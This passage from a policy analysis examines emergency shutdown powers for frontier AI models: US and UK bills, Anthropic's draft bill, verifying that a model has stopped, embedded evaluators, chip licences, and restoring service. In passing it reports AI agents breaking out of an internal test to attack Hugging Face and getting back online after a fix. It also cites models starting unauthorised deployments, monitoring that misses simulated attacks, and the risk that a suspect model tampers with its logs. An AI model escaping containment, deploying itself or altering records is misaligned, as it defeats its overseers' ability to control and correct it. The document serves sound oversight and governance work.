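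Adding the scores is questionable because expected harm is size multiplied by probability. A well-known prompt that makes one minor attack slightly easier for beginners might score 1, 0, 3 and 3, which also adds up to 7. The Forum partly addresses this by letting capability gain limit the rest of the rating.

A bigger problem is that a score describes the jailbreak but not where people are using the model. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It draws on experience with CVSS, a scale for software vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing repair deadlines on CVSS scores and adopted a method that takes more account of context. Kumari reports that Microsoft also favours judging incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access.

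The companies' control of the scoring is also a concern. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, has reported jailbreaks to several developers. His *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes developers that listen but contest the severity and set their own timetable for repairs. The rule about zero gain matches Anthropic's defence in June, and if Anthropic's tests were right, the Fable 5 finding would be a CJS-0. The rule is sensible, but someone other than the developer should decide whether a weaker model can do the same thing.

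Anthropic's promised response also comes rather late. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic will begin preliminary countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Some countermeasures, such as a cap on suspicious requests, are minor enough to begin before anyone has confirmed the severity.

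### Standards of proof in law

Lawmakers write emergency powers using phrases such as "credible risk" or "imminent danger", or require that harm has already occurred, rather than setting a probability. Each phrase leaves some doubt about how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, but all three responses to the invented break-ins were worthwhile at lower probabilities.

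A credible-risk standard lets officials act early. Even an alert with a 1% chance of being real might count as credible, so the standard suits restrictions that cause little disruption. It is dangerous as the only test for a worldwide shutdown, because an official could nearly always find some credible risk in a powerful model.

Imminence concerns how soon the harm will come, not how likely it is. The FRONTIER Act's definition, which covers present and impending risks, fits an agent moving towards a hospital's network. It fits less well if a model has spent months adding small security flaws to its customers' software, because an official might be almost certain of the danger and still be unable to show that a catastrophe is near.

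If officials wait for harm before ordering a pause, they have the best evidence, but there is often little harm left to prevent. Waiting makes some sense if the harm is continuing or likely to recur. The AI Kill Switch Act largely takes this approach, though some of the incidents it covers involve no injury or damage.

A law could require stronger evidence for more drastic measures. Under the Kill Switch Act, however, the Secretary needs the same finding to slow a model down as to shut it off. It would be better to allow a short cap on use when there is a credible risk, and to require convincing evidence of an imminent catastrophe before a worldwide suspension. Officials could cite past harm as evidence, but they would not have to wait for harm before acting. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree in advance on criteria for detecting a loss of control, which would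 make such findings depend less on the official's judgement.

### Stopping first and checking afterwards

Pausing a model before checking the alarm prevents only the harm the model would do during the check. C should therefore include only the losses from pausing for that long, and H only the harm the model would do in that time.

In the invented case, suspending the model costs $2 million an hour, so stopping it before a two-hour check costs $4 million. If the agents would do $50 million of damage in that time, the developer should stop first once the probability of real danger exceeds 8%. If they would do only $5 million, it should check first unless that probability is at least 80%. The speed of the harm can matter more than its eventual size. Officials in June had a stronger case for checking Amazon's evidence first than they would have had if an agent were already breaking into computers.

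If a public service stops at the first plausible alarm, anyone who can fake a dangerous session can take it offline, including a competitor or a criminal who wants defenders to lose their best tool. People who have ordered a costly stop may also read ambiguous evidence as proof that they were right. Both are much stronger objections to suspending a whole model than to ending one job. For narrow measures, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for research.

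### Preserving the evidence

Stopping a system first and investigating later works only if the evidence survives, and the stop or the repair may destroy it. Switching off a server erases its working memory, so staff should save a copy first if they can do so without leaving the agent free to act. If engineers then improve the classifier, they should keep the old one in an isolated environment so that someone can still test whether the jailbreak really got past it.

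To reproduce an incident, investigators need the exact version of the model, its system prompt, classifiers and settings, and the whole conversation, including any documents and tool results the model read. For an agent, they also need its stored memory, the files it changed, and records of its network connections and the passwords it used. Some of this may never have been recorded. If a customer's contract forbids the developer from keeping prompts, the customer may have the only copy.

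Even with a complete record, reproducing an incident can take many attempts, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. Investigators would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, so two failed attempts are weak evidence that the report was a false alarm.

Staff should also keep a random sample of sessions that the detector did not flag, subject to privacy rules. Investigators can count false alarms by reviewing the flagged sessions, but they need to check unflagged ones to find what the detector missed. If ten sessions in a million are dangerous, a small random sample will probably contain none of them, so investigators should add unflagged sessions that resemble the confirmed cases.

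The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve records would begin only with an order, and by then the company may have deleted useful logs as a matter of routine. The duty should begin with the first serious alert. Officials who order a stop should also have to preserve their own evidence, so that engineers can try to reproduce the problem. In June, Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of the jailbreak.

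## Checking that a model has stopped and deciding when it may return

By about 10 p.m. on June 12, 2026, anyone with a Claude account could see that Fable 5 was gone. Users could not see whether Anthropic was still running the model on its own research machines. A company that reports that it has stopped a model may be making any of three claims:

- The public service is off.
- No copy is running on any machine under the developer's control.
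- No copy is running anywhere.

An outsider can check in an afternoon that the public service is off. Checking that the model has also stopped on the developer's own machines requires access to the developer's systems. If the weights have ever left the developer, nobody can currently prove that every copy has stopped.

An order should require a company either to end users' access or to stop inference altogether, depending on the danger. If members of the public are using a jailbreak, ending their access is enough. Doing so would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in an internal test. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order either measure, but officials in a hurry could easily choose the wrong one.

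### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests from ordinary accounts | Whether the model still answers through a given route | Internal use, private arrangements with selected customers, the same model under another name |
| The developer's logs | Which jobs ran, where and with which model | Jobs that nobody logged, records that someone has altered |
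| A cloud host's records | Which accounts rent machines and how heavily they use them | The model inside a rented machine, machines from other suppliers |
| Power and network data | Whether machines are busy, whether large files have left | Which model is running |
| On-site inspection | What is loaded on the machines that inspectors examine | Other sites, anything that starts after they leave |

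Test requests have to cover every route to the model, including the cloud hosts. An answer doesn't prove that the model is still running, because another model may have produced it. In June, some requests for Fable 5 quietly went to a weaker model. A dishonest company could also keep the suspended model running under its fallback's name. Testers can tell the two apart by their results. Suppose the suspended model solves 80% of a set of hard problems and the fallback solves 50%. On 100 problems, chance will usually move either score by only about five points, so a score of 79 from the supposed fallback would be strong evidence that the suspended model is still running. This test requires someone to record the original model's score before the stop.

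The developer's own machines are harder to check, even if the developer is honest. In July OpenAI overlooked one version of the model it was trying to stop. An order should therefore cover every version derived from the named model, and the developer needs an up-to-date list of those versions.

Logs are also less reliable when the model itself is under suspicion. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes research at four leading developers that found their models could already start small unauthorised deployments inside the companies. Automated monitoring may miss these. Axios reports that when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time. An auditor should therefore look for records that the model could not have reached, such as a cloud host's bills or an electricity meter.

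A meter is useful if a whole building is supposed to be idle, but it will show nothing unusual if a developer has 100,000 chips at work and a hidden copy uses 16 of them. Network data has a similar weakness. Sending out a terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes and stands out, but a thief could spread the transfer over a month at about 3 megabits per second, which is less than many video streams use. The answers from a model in use are smaller still, because a million words of text take up only a few megabytes.

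### Preservation, confirmation and audit

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order preserves the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notifies users and confirms that it has complied. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives then requires the Secretary to verify compliance through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

Preserving the weights means keeping a complete, usable copy after the shutdown. The auditor should check that the company has stored this copy where no running system can load it.

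The audit clause is better than nothing, but it has gaps. The duty to audit begins only when the company confirms, which it must do "as soon as practicable". A slow company can delay its own audit, though the Secretary could use a separate power to investigate and issue subpoenas. The audit has no deadline either. Because the methods are alternatives, the Secretary could rely on telemetry alone and so check the company's confirmation only against its own records. That may be enough for a jailbreak, but it would be a poor check on a model that may have tampered with the records.

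The public might never learn the result. The Secretary has to tell Congress why the order was issued, what it required and which company received it, but doesn't have to say whether the company complied. Nonpublic information that the company submits is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

A developer may also be unable to confirm that its model has stopped on another company's cloud service. Anthropic cannot see into the Amazon accounts that run its models on Bedrock, so it cannot confirm from its own knowledge that those copies have stopped. The Secretary might need a separate order for Amazon, and if the Act's revenue test applies model by model, the Act would cover Amazon only if it had earned $500 million from that model the year before. A simpler rule would require the developer to name every host in its confirmation and each host to submit its own.

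### Evaluators who already have a desk

A federal inspector might need a day to arrive and much longer to learn how the company's systems work, but some outsiders already have access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

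Those exclusions would hardly matter here. To confirm a stop, METR has to check whether any machine is running the model, which doesn't require knowing what customers typed or how the model is built. It could probably report within hours that it had found no running copy on Anthropic's own systems, but, like Anthropic, it couldn't see whether the model was still running on Bedrock.

However, the announced terms cover risk assessments that METR publishes and don't give it this job. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a wider role for embedded evaluators, including verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents. Confirming a stop would be a small addition to that role. The task should go to an evaluator with METR's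 rights, because Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators need the company's approval to publish anything.

OpenAI's agreements are further from what an emergency would require. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on a handful of models, starting in early December, and says Transluce will not have employee-like access. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and one of the two models in the July attack was internal-only.

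Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's pre-approval. The team also has no access to the company's internal chat. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Such requests may work over four months, but in an emergency the person who remembers a forgotten copy of the model could easily be someone nobody thought to approve.

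The scope is also in dispute. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI now interprets it as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the same sort of work as checking compliance with a stop order.

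Most of the disagreement is over trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared leaks to rivals. A rival would learn almost nothing from a statement that no copy of a model was running at 6 p.m., so such a statement should be much easier to agree on than a research report. If the model's existence is secret, the evaluator could make the statement only to the regulator. The agreements would need to let evaluators see the list of running jobs from the moment of an order, phone a duty engineer, and report to the regulator that day.

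Evaluators would also need tools they can trust. After the July attack, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. A list of running jobs is much shorter than months of transcripts, so evaluators could read more of it themselves. Any AI they use should not be the model they are trying to stop, or one closely related to it.

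### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A stop order depends on whoever controls the servers to carry it out. A US developer that rents servers in Ireland can shut down a model there as easily as in Ohio, though American inspectors would probably need Irish cooperation to visit. The Act lets the Secretary investigate abroad only where applicable law allows. A stop order is harder to enforce when a customer runs the developer's model on its own servers. The developer can require the customer by contract to stop, but must then rely on it to comply and report honestly. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers in 2023 to keep control of access to their models and to take care when a partner holds the weights.

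Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded or a thief has copied. An order can still remove the official download and stop the large cloud companies from offering the model as a service, which leaves only the people who can run it themselves. A model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a criminal group could easily afford to rent the machines under a false name. The order reduces the number of users, but the most determined attackers may be among those who remain.

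In the earlier example of agents breaking into networks, withdrawing web access for a day was worthwhile if the chance of real danger was above 2.5%. If stolen copies would do 90% of the harm even with access withdrawn, that threshold rises to 25%. Shutting the model down completely can increase the harm, because defenders lose access while thieves keep their copies. After a theft, it may be better to keep the hosted model running for vetted security teams and concentrate on warning likely targets.

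A stop can still help in such a case, because the hosted service is usually the cheapest and easiest way to misuse a model. Closing it may also give software makers time to repair vulnerabilities that the model can exploit. If the weights are still inside the company, a stop gives staff a chance to fix the security flaw before anyone takes them. But an official who announces that a stolen model "has been shut down" would mislead people who need to protect themselves.

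### Chips that run only with a licence

The other way to reach a copy outside the developer's control is through the chips that run it. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which CNAS called an operating licence.

In a typical design, each chip has its own identity and stores one half of a pair of cryptographic keys. The licensing authority keeps the other half secret and uses it to sign a licence, a short message that allows a certain chip to run until, for example, March 31. The chip can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new one. The authority can therefore stop a data centre without the operator's cooperation by refusing the next renewal.

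Some of the parts already exist, since modern AI chips can check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and some can prove their identity to a remote computer. CNAS itself said that such mechanisms would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Someone who owns the chip can try to set back its clock, load an older version of its software with a known flaw, or disturb its power supply at the moment it checks the licence, and a thief with a stolen model and a rack of chips would have months to try these attacks.

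Most of the visible work since 2024 has focused on locating chips, which is an easier problem. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and by the end of that year Nvidia was developing optional monitoring software that could help with this. A location check can expose a smuggled chip but can't turn it off. Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips, and in August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that doing so would be a gift to hackers.

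Reber's company has an interest in selling chips without such controls, but the danger is real. Someone who stole the secret key could license smuggled chips, and someone who blocked renewals could stop lawful chips from working. Splitting the key among several organisations would make it harder to steal, but renewals could then fail in more ways.

Mass failure is harder to prevent by design, because a chip gets no new licence whether officials refuse to renew it or the licensing office breaks down. Suppose licences last 30 days and expire on different dates. If the office breaks down for a day, about 3% of the chips stop. But if officials refuse all renewals in an emergency, half the chips are still running after 15 days. With one-day licences, a refusal stops every chip within a day, but so does a day-long breakdown. Any extra time that keeps a chip running through a breakdown also keeps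 it running for just as long after a refusal. Even one day would have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents did much of the work in 13 hours.

A licence also applies to a chip whatever model is running on it, so refusing licences to a shared data centre would stop a hospital's software along with the dangerous copy. Licensing doesn't affect chips already sold without the mechanism, or chips from countries that don't take part. CNAS recognised that countries would have to coordinate. Chip licences may eventually help against a large stolen deployment that runs for weeks, but they are poorly suited to emergencies.

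### Bringing a model back

When OpenAI first tried to resume in July, staff had repaired the damage but hadn't shown that the agents couldn't get out again. The agents were back on the internet by the next day.

OpenAI was much more careful after the attack on Hugging Face came to light. It reports that it paused inference in its research clusters for every frontier-model run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload (a training run, test or other job) to decide whether it could resume, prioritizing safety and alignment research. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Jobs that run untrusted code now need stronger isolation, and the network controls should keep a single breach from giving access to the internet. On August 18, a significant number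 of workloads for Astra, the more dangerous model, were still paused.

This procedure is useful because a workload stays off by default until somebody has cleared it. A public service could return in the same way. Ordinary conversation might come back on the first day, coding without internet access a few days later, and long-running agents only after engineers have tested the repair. The weakness is that OpenAI both set the requirements and decided when it had met them. Forlini reports that OpenAI's framework had already committed the company to pause development at the "Critical" threshold until it had worked out further safeguards, and OpenAI was the judge under that commitment too.

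Aviation has a more demanding procedure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. On March 12, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China had already done so and the European Union did so that day. The FAA grounded it the next day, after new evidence linked the two crashes. The order had no end date, and it shifted the burden of proof from those who wanted to stop the planes to Boeing, which now had to show that they were safe.

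That took 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to limit how often it could push the nose down. Pilots had to train in a simulator. Airlines had to test the sensors on each stored plane and fly it without passengers before putting it back into service. The FAA also certified each newly built MAX itself, a job it had previously let Boeing do. European regulators did their own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX only in January 2023.

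A model may run on the developer's own platform and on three clouds, and an updated classifier can reach the clouds later, as Anthropic's did in August. Someone should therefore check the repair on each platform before the model returns there, just as planes are inspected individually.

The 20-month pause doesn't transfer so well to AI. An airliner can sell for decades, but a frontier model's successor usually arrives within a year, so a pause that long is in effect a ban. This makes it more important to decide what happens if nobody acts. An order that expires by default may let a dangerous model return because an official was slow, while one that continues by default lets the official keep a harmless model off the market by doing nothing.

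The best default probably depends on whether anyone has confirmed the danger. An order based on an unchecked report could lapse after a week unless officials or an independent tester can reproduce the problem. Any time the company spends withholding evidence should not count toward that week, since it would otherwise gain by stalling. Once someone has confirmed the fault, the order should stay in force until the developer shows that it has made the repair. The Kill Switch Act sets neither an end date nor a test for return, and companies must petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, long before most could have repaired anything. The British amendment would at least make operators deal with the danger and monitor for new incidents before resuming. Fable 5 came back on terms that Anthropic and the government negotiated during the stop.

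The developer should have to show that it can reproduce the original fault, that the repair prevents that fault and close variations on it, that related versions don't share the fault, and that monitoring would catch a recurrence. Officials shouldn't demand proof that the model is safe in general or has no jailbreaks, because no developer could provide such proof.

Even a repair that passes every test may not have eliminated the fault. If engineers run 30,000 tests and the fault never appears, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 10,000 sessions. On a service with a million sessions a day, that still allows up to 100 occurrences daily. This would be acceptable if the fault were a mildly rude answer, but not if it were an attack on somebody's network.

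The developer could first reopen the service to 1% of its traffic and watch closely. If the fault still occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a week at that level would produce perhaps one incident and give about an even chance of seeing the fault. Reopening to everyone at once would produce about 70 incidents in a week.

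## Who may order a stop and how the power is limited

The developer, a technical agency, a minister or a court could order a model stopped. Each has a different weakness, so most proposals divide the job. Somebody other than whoever gave the order should be able to overturn it if it was wrong.

### Knowledge, independence and accountability

The developer knows the model best but is the least independent, because it loses income when the model is stopped and answers mainly to its investors and customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that even the FRONTIER Act would let companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model decide whether to do so, although it welcomes the government's power to halt the model afterwards.

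A technical agency can hire people who would have thought to try Amazon's prompts on a weaker model, but its independence depends on who can overrule it. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license outside evaluators. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official and consult them about an order, but could ignore their advice. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, a subordinate. Neither bill therefore gives experts the final decision. Experts also aren't always the first to see a danger. The FAA still saw no basis for grounding the 737 MAX after China had grounded it.

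A minister can act the same day, and the legislature can demand an explanation afterwards, as a House committee did in July. But a minister will rarely understand the technical evidence and may have political reasons to favour one company over another.

A court is the most independent of the four that could order a stop. A judge gives reasons, and a higher court can reverse the ruling. Judges will sometimes rule against the administration even when it invokes national security. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic won a preliminary victory in a federal court in California over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. But a judge has limited knowledge, and at eight on a Friday evening may have only what the government has filed.

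It makes sense for an agency to establish the facts, a minister to make the urgent decision and a court to be able to cancel it. The main disagreement is over when the court should get involved.

### Anthropic's plan to put a judge first

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. To suspend a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

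Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls this bar absurdly high. He says Commerce would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that finding. The draft also tells the judge to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but not how leaving the model running might harm everyone else. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but thinks a weaker shutdown power might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

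A judge applying this standard would probably have refused to suspend Fable 5 in June, which would have been right given the evidence. The judge would also have had to refuse to stop the agents inside Hugging Face, unless Commerce could show that they were about to cause a billion dollars of damage.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power is open to abuse, but not a standard so high that the power is never used (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that the bill would not replace export controls. This undermines the plan because the Commerce Department, which would have to satisfy a judge under the new law, also runs the export controls and could still send another letter like June's without going to court.

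*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on October 20 that the company would change the text. The changes Cimino promised mostly concern state law. He wants to clarify that states keep a role in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. This matters to California because Calvin reads the draft as stopping states from suspending models themselves. Cimino offered only further discussion of the judge's standard. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described an early, private draft on November 5, and no revised text seems to have appeared since.

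Cimino compares the plan to workplace-safety law. As thezvi points out, that law lets officials get a temporary order from a judge without telling the employer first. The order lasts at most five days unless the employer gets a hearing. A similar rule for AI would let a judge stop a model within hours on the government's evidence alone and hear the developer the following week.

### When could a wrongly stopped developer get its model back?

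Suppose an official orders a model shut down at noon on March 1 because of a report, and the developer can prove that afternoon that the report is worthless.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. For an order issued on March 1, the developer would have a decision by March 6 if it asked at once, or by March 8 if it took the full 48 hours.

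The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't expressly require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could file on March 1. The developer has 60 days to file under the Act, but the judges have no deadline to rule. Appeals courts can suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, so a developer with good evidence might get its model back within days, though this isn't guaranteed.

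The FRONTIER Act gives the developer more rights but makes it wait much longer. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary of Commerce must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Once the order is issued, the developer can ask the Secretary to rescind it and must get an answer within 14 days. It can also request a hearing, which must produce a decision within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. This is a real improvement, since Anthropic said in June that it had received only a verbal account, although the Secretary may choose the hearing officer.

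Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the developer lost its hearing on March 31, the Secretary would have until April 7 to issue a final order, and a judge could examine the evidence only after that. If the Secretary never issued one, the provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, on April 15, without any court having reviewed it. Fable 5 was off for 19 days, and under the Act an official could impose a shutdown of the same length without having to defend it to a judge.

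An exception covers claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It may not cover a claim that the Secretary punished a critic by using a valid power.

| Proposal | Before the stop | Official's answer to the developer | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce must persuade a judge | Not needed | Before the stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No hearing | Within five days of a petition; silence means no | From the day of the order, with no deadline for a ruling |
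| FRONTIER Act | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | 14 days on a request to rescind, 30 days on a hearing | Only after a final order, which may never come |
| UK amendment | As much notice as possible | None described | High Court, perhaps before the stop |

The British timetable is the hardest to predict, because "as much notice as possible" could mean a week or no notice at all. The High Court has a judge on call for urgent cases, so a day's notice might be enough to bring a challenge. But in Computer Weekly's account, the data centre's operator gets the notice and the right to challenge. A developer that rents space there would depend on the operator to go to court.

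In the earlier hypothetical case, where a suspension costs $48 million a day, a mistaken one would cost $240 million over five days and almost $2.2 billion over 45. Neither American bill's emergency provisions offer compensation, so a developer that wins its challenge can run its model again but still bears the loss.

In the same case, waiting a day for a judge would allow $100 million of harm if the danger were real. Whether the judge rules before or after the stop matters much more if a ruling takes a month than if it takes two hours. The best arrangement is probably to let an official stop the model first, as the Kill Switch Act does, and require a judge to rule within days, with the FRONTIER Act's access to evidence. The FRONTIER Act may still change. Trahan outlined a revision on November 19 but has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA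 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Political favouritism

CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, sees a pattern in the administration's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the export letter came after it declined to withdraw Fable 5. But CEPA also reports that OpenAI limited the release of its best model because of White House concerns, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure.

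The FRONTIER Act has the best safeguards on this power. A final order needs written findings, and the Secretary must publish it and explain any redactions. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days, including provisional orders, which the public might never see. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the Act. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This largely closes the gap that both the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft leave open. An official could still try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the foreign military intelligence cited in June.

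Threats to shut down a system are harder to control than formal orders. A minister who mentions a shutdown by phone may get a concession without signing anything, and a company that has given in is unlikely to sue. Secrecy makes such pressure easier to apply. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House described its voluntary framework for reviewing new models to a handful of companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from left and right have asked it to publish them. The Center for American Progress argues that such steps, together with the June order, already amount to a licensing system.

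An official can also favour a friend by not stopping a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress must list the orders but not the referrals that led to no order. Adding those referrals would take little work and would make such favouritism much easier to notice.

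### Reporting a problem to the person who can shut you down

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary who receives incident reports also issues shutdown orders, so a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in its model has less reason to report it. The Act exempts companies' submissions from freedom-of-information requests, and a company that volunteers a violation may receive a smaller fine, but the fine matters less than the shutdown to a company about to lose its main product.

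Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but the June order probably strengthened it. CEPA reports that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, yet Anthropic still lost the model three days after launch. Outside researchers may also hesitate if they want a flaw fixed without their customers losing the product.

Mandatory reports by evaluators take some of the choice away from developers, but evaluators have incentives of their own. Anthropic's draft lets the developer pay them, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The 72 hours start when they finish their assessment, so an evaluator who fears the consequences can take longer to finish. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but wouldn't need a licence, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This matters more because, as thezvi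 notes, the evaluator may be the government's only source of information inside the company. The FRONTIER Act requires licences and rules on conflicts of interest. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, which helps when a company decides to keep quiet and an employee disagrees.

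The FRONTIER Act gives developers a chance to fix a problem before they receive an order, which is probably the most useful incentive to report early. Early reporting gives a developer time to make the repair and keep its model running, a chance it may lose if it hides the problem until it is urgent.

### Hijacking the switch

An attacker who can trigger a stop could take away defenders' best tool just before an attack. The Washington Examiner went further, saying in a headline that a kill switch would cause doomsday. The risk depends on where the switch is. Under the American bills, the company operates its own controls, so someone who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could send a false order but could not turn off a server. The British plan puts shutdown equipment in every data centre. If operators all bought the same equipment, one flaw could expose many of them.

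A forged order may be the easier attack. An email apparently from the Secretary might demand a shutdown within 90 minutes. The FRONTIER Act makes an order effective as soon as the company receives it and sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, so a lawyer may well advise the company to obey before checking. Neither bill's emergency provisions specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. The company could do so in a few minutes by calling back on a number agreed in advance. It should also check any message lifting an order, since a forged one could put a dangerous model back into service.

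Companies usually protect the power to stop a system by requiring two people to approve its use. For example, requiring any two of three managers to agree to a worldwide suspension makes a wrongful stop much less likely, as with two-out-of-three voting among detectors. This assumes that a thief has to steal each login separately, and a good phishing email sent to all three managers could defeat the rule. If each manager answers the phone at night 95% of the time, at least two will be reachable about 99% of the time, so the rule would seldom delay a real stop. One person should be enough to end a single agent's job, because a hijacker would gain little from doing so.

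### Military systems that no company may switch off

On June 5, a week before the order against Anthropic, the administration issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a clause requiring national security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their personnel depend on. The clause also covers material changes made without the government's knowledge and approval.

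The presidential memorandum reflects a reasonable fear that a supplier will withdraw a model in the middle of a military operation because it disapproves of the mission. But the Kill Switch Act would require developers to have the same capability that the memorandum is meant to remove, and it has no exception for military customers. A statute overrides a presidential memorandum, so the Act would prevail if Congress passed it. Until then, a developer that sells to the military may have to promise in its contract that it can't stop its own model.

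The government's approval may be meant to cover disabling a model as well as modifying it. A company could then keep a switch, but would need permission before cutting off a military model, even one that had begun to misbehave. Rolling back to an earlier version or tightening a classifier might also count as a material change.

The military could instead run its own copy on its own servers, beyond the developer's control. This would solve the commander's problem but not the safety problem, because the copy would have the same faults as the original. An officer would need the authority to stop it, and the developer would need a way to warn that officer at any hour. The FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for either, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

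### Allies who lost access

Just Security observes that in June the United States made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum says no supplier should be able to do to the United States. Many allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

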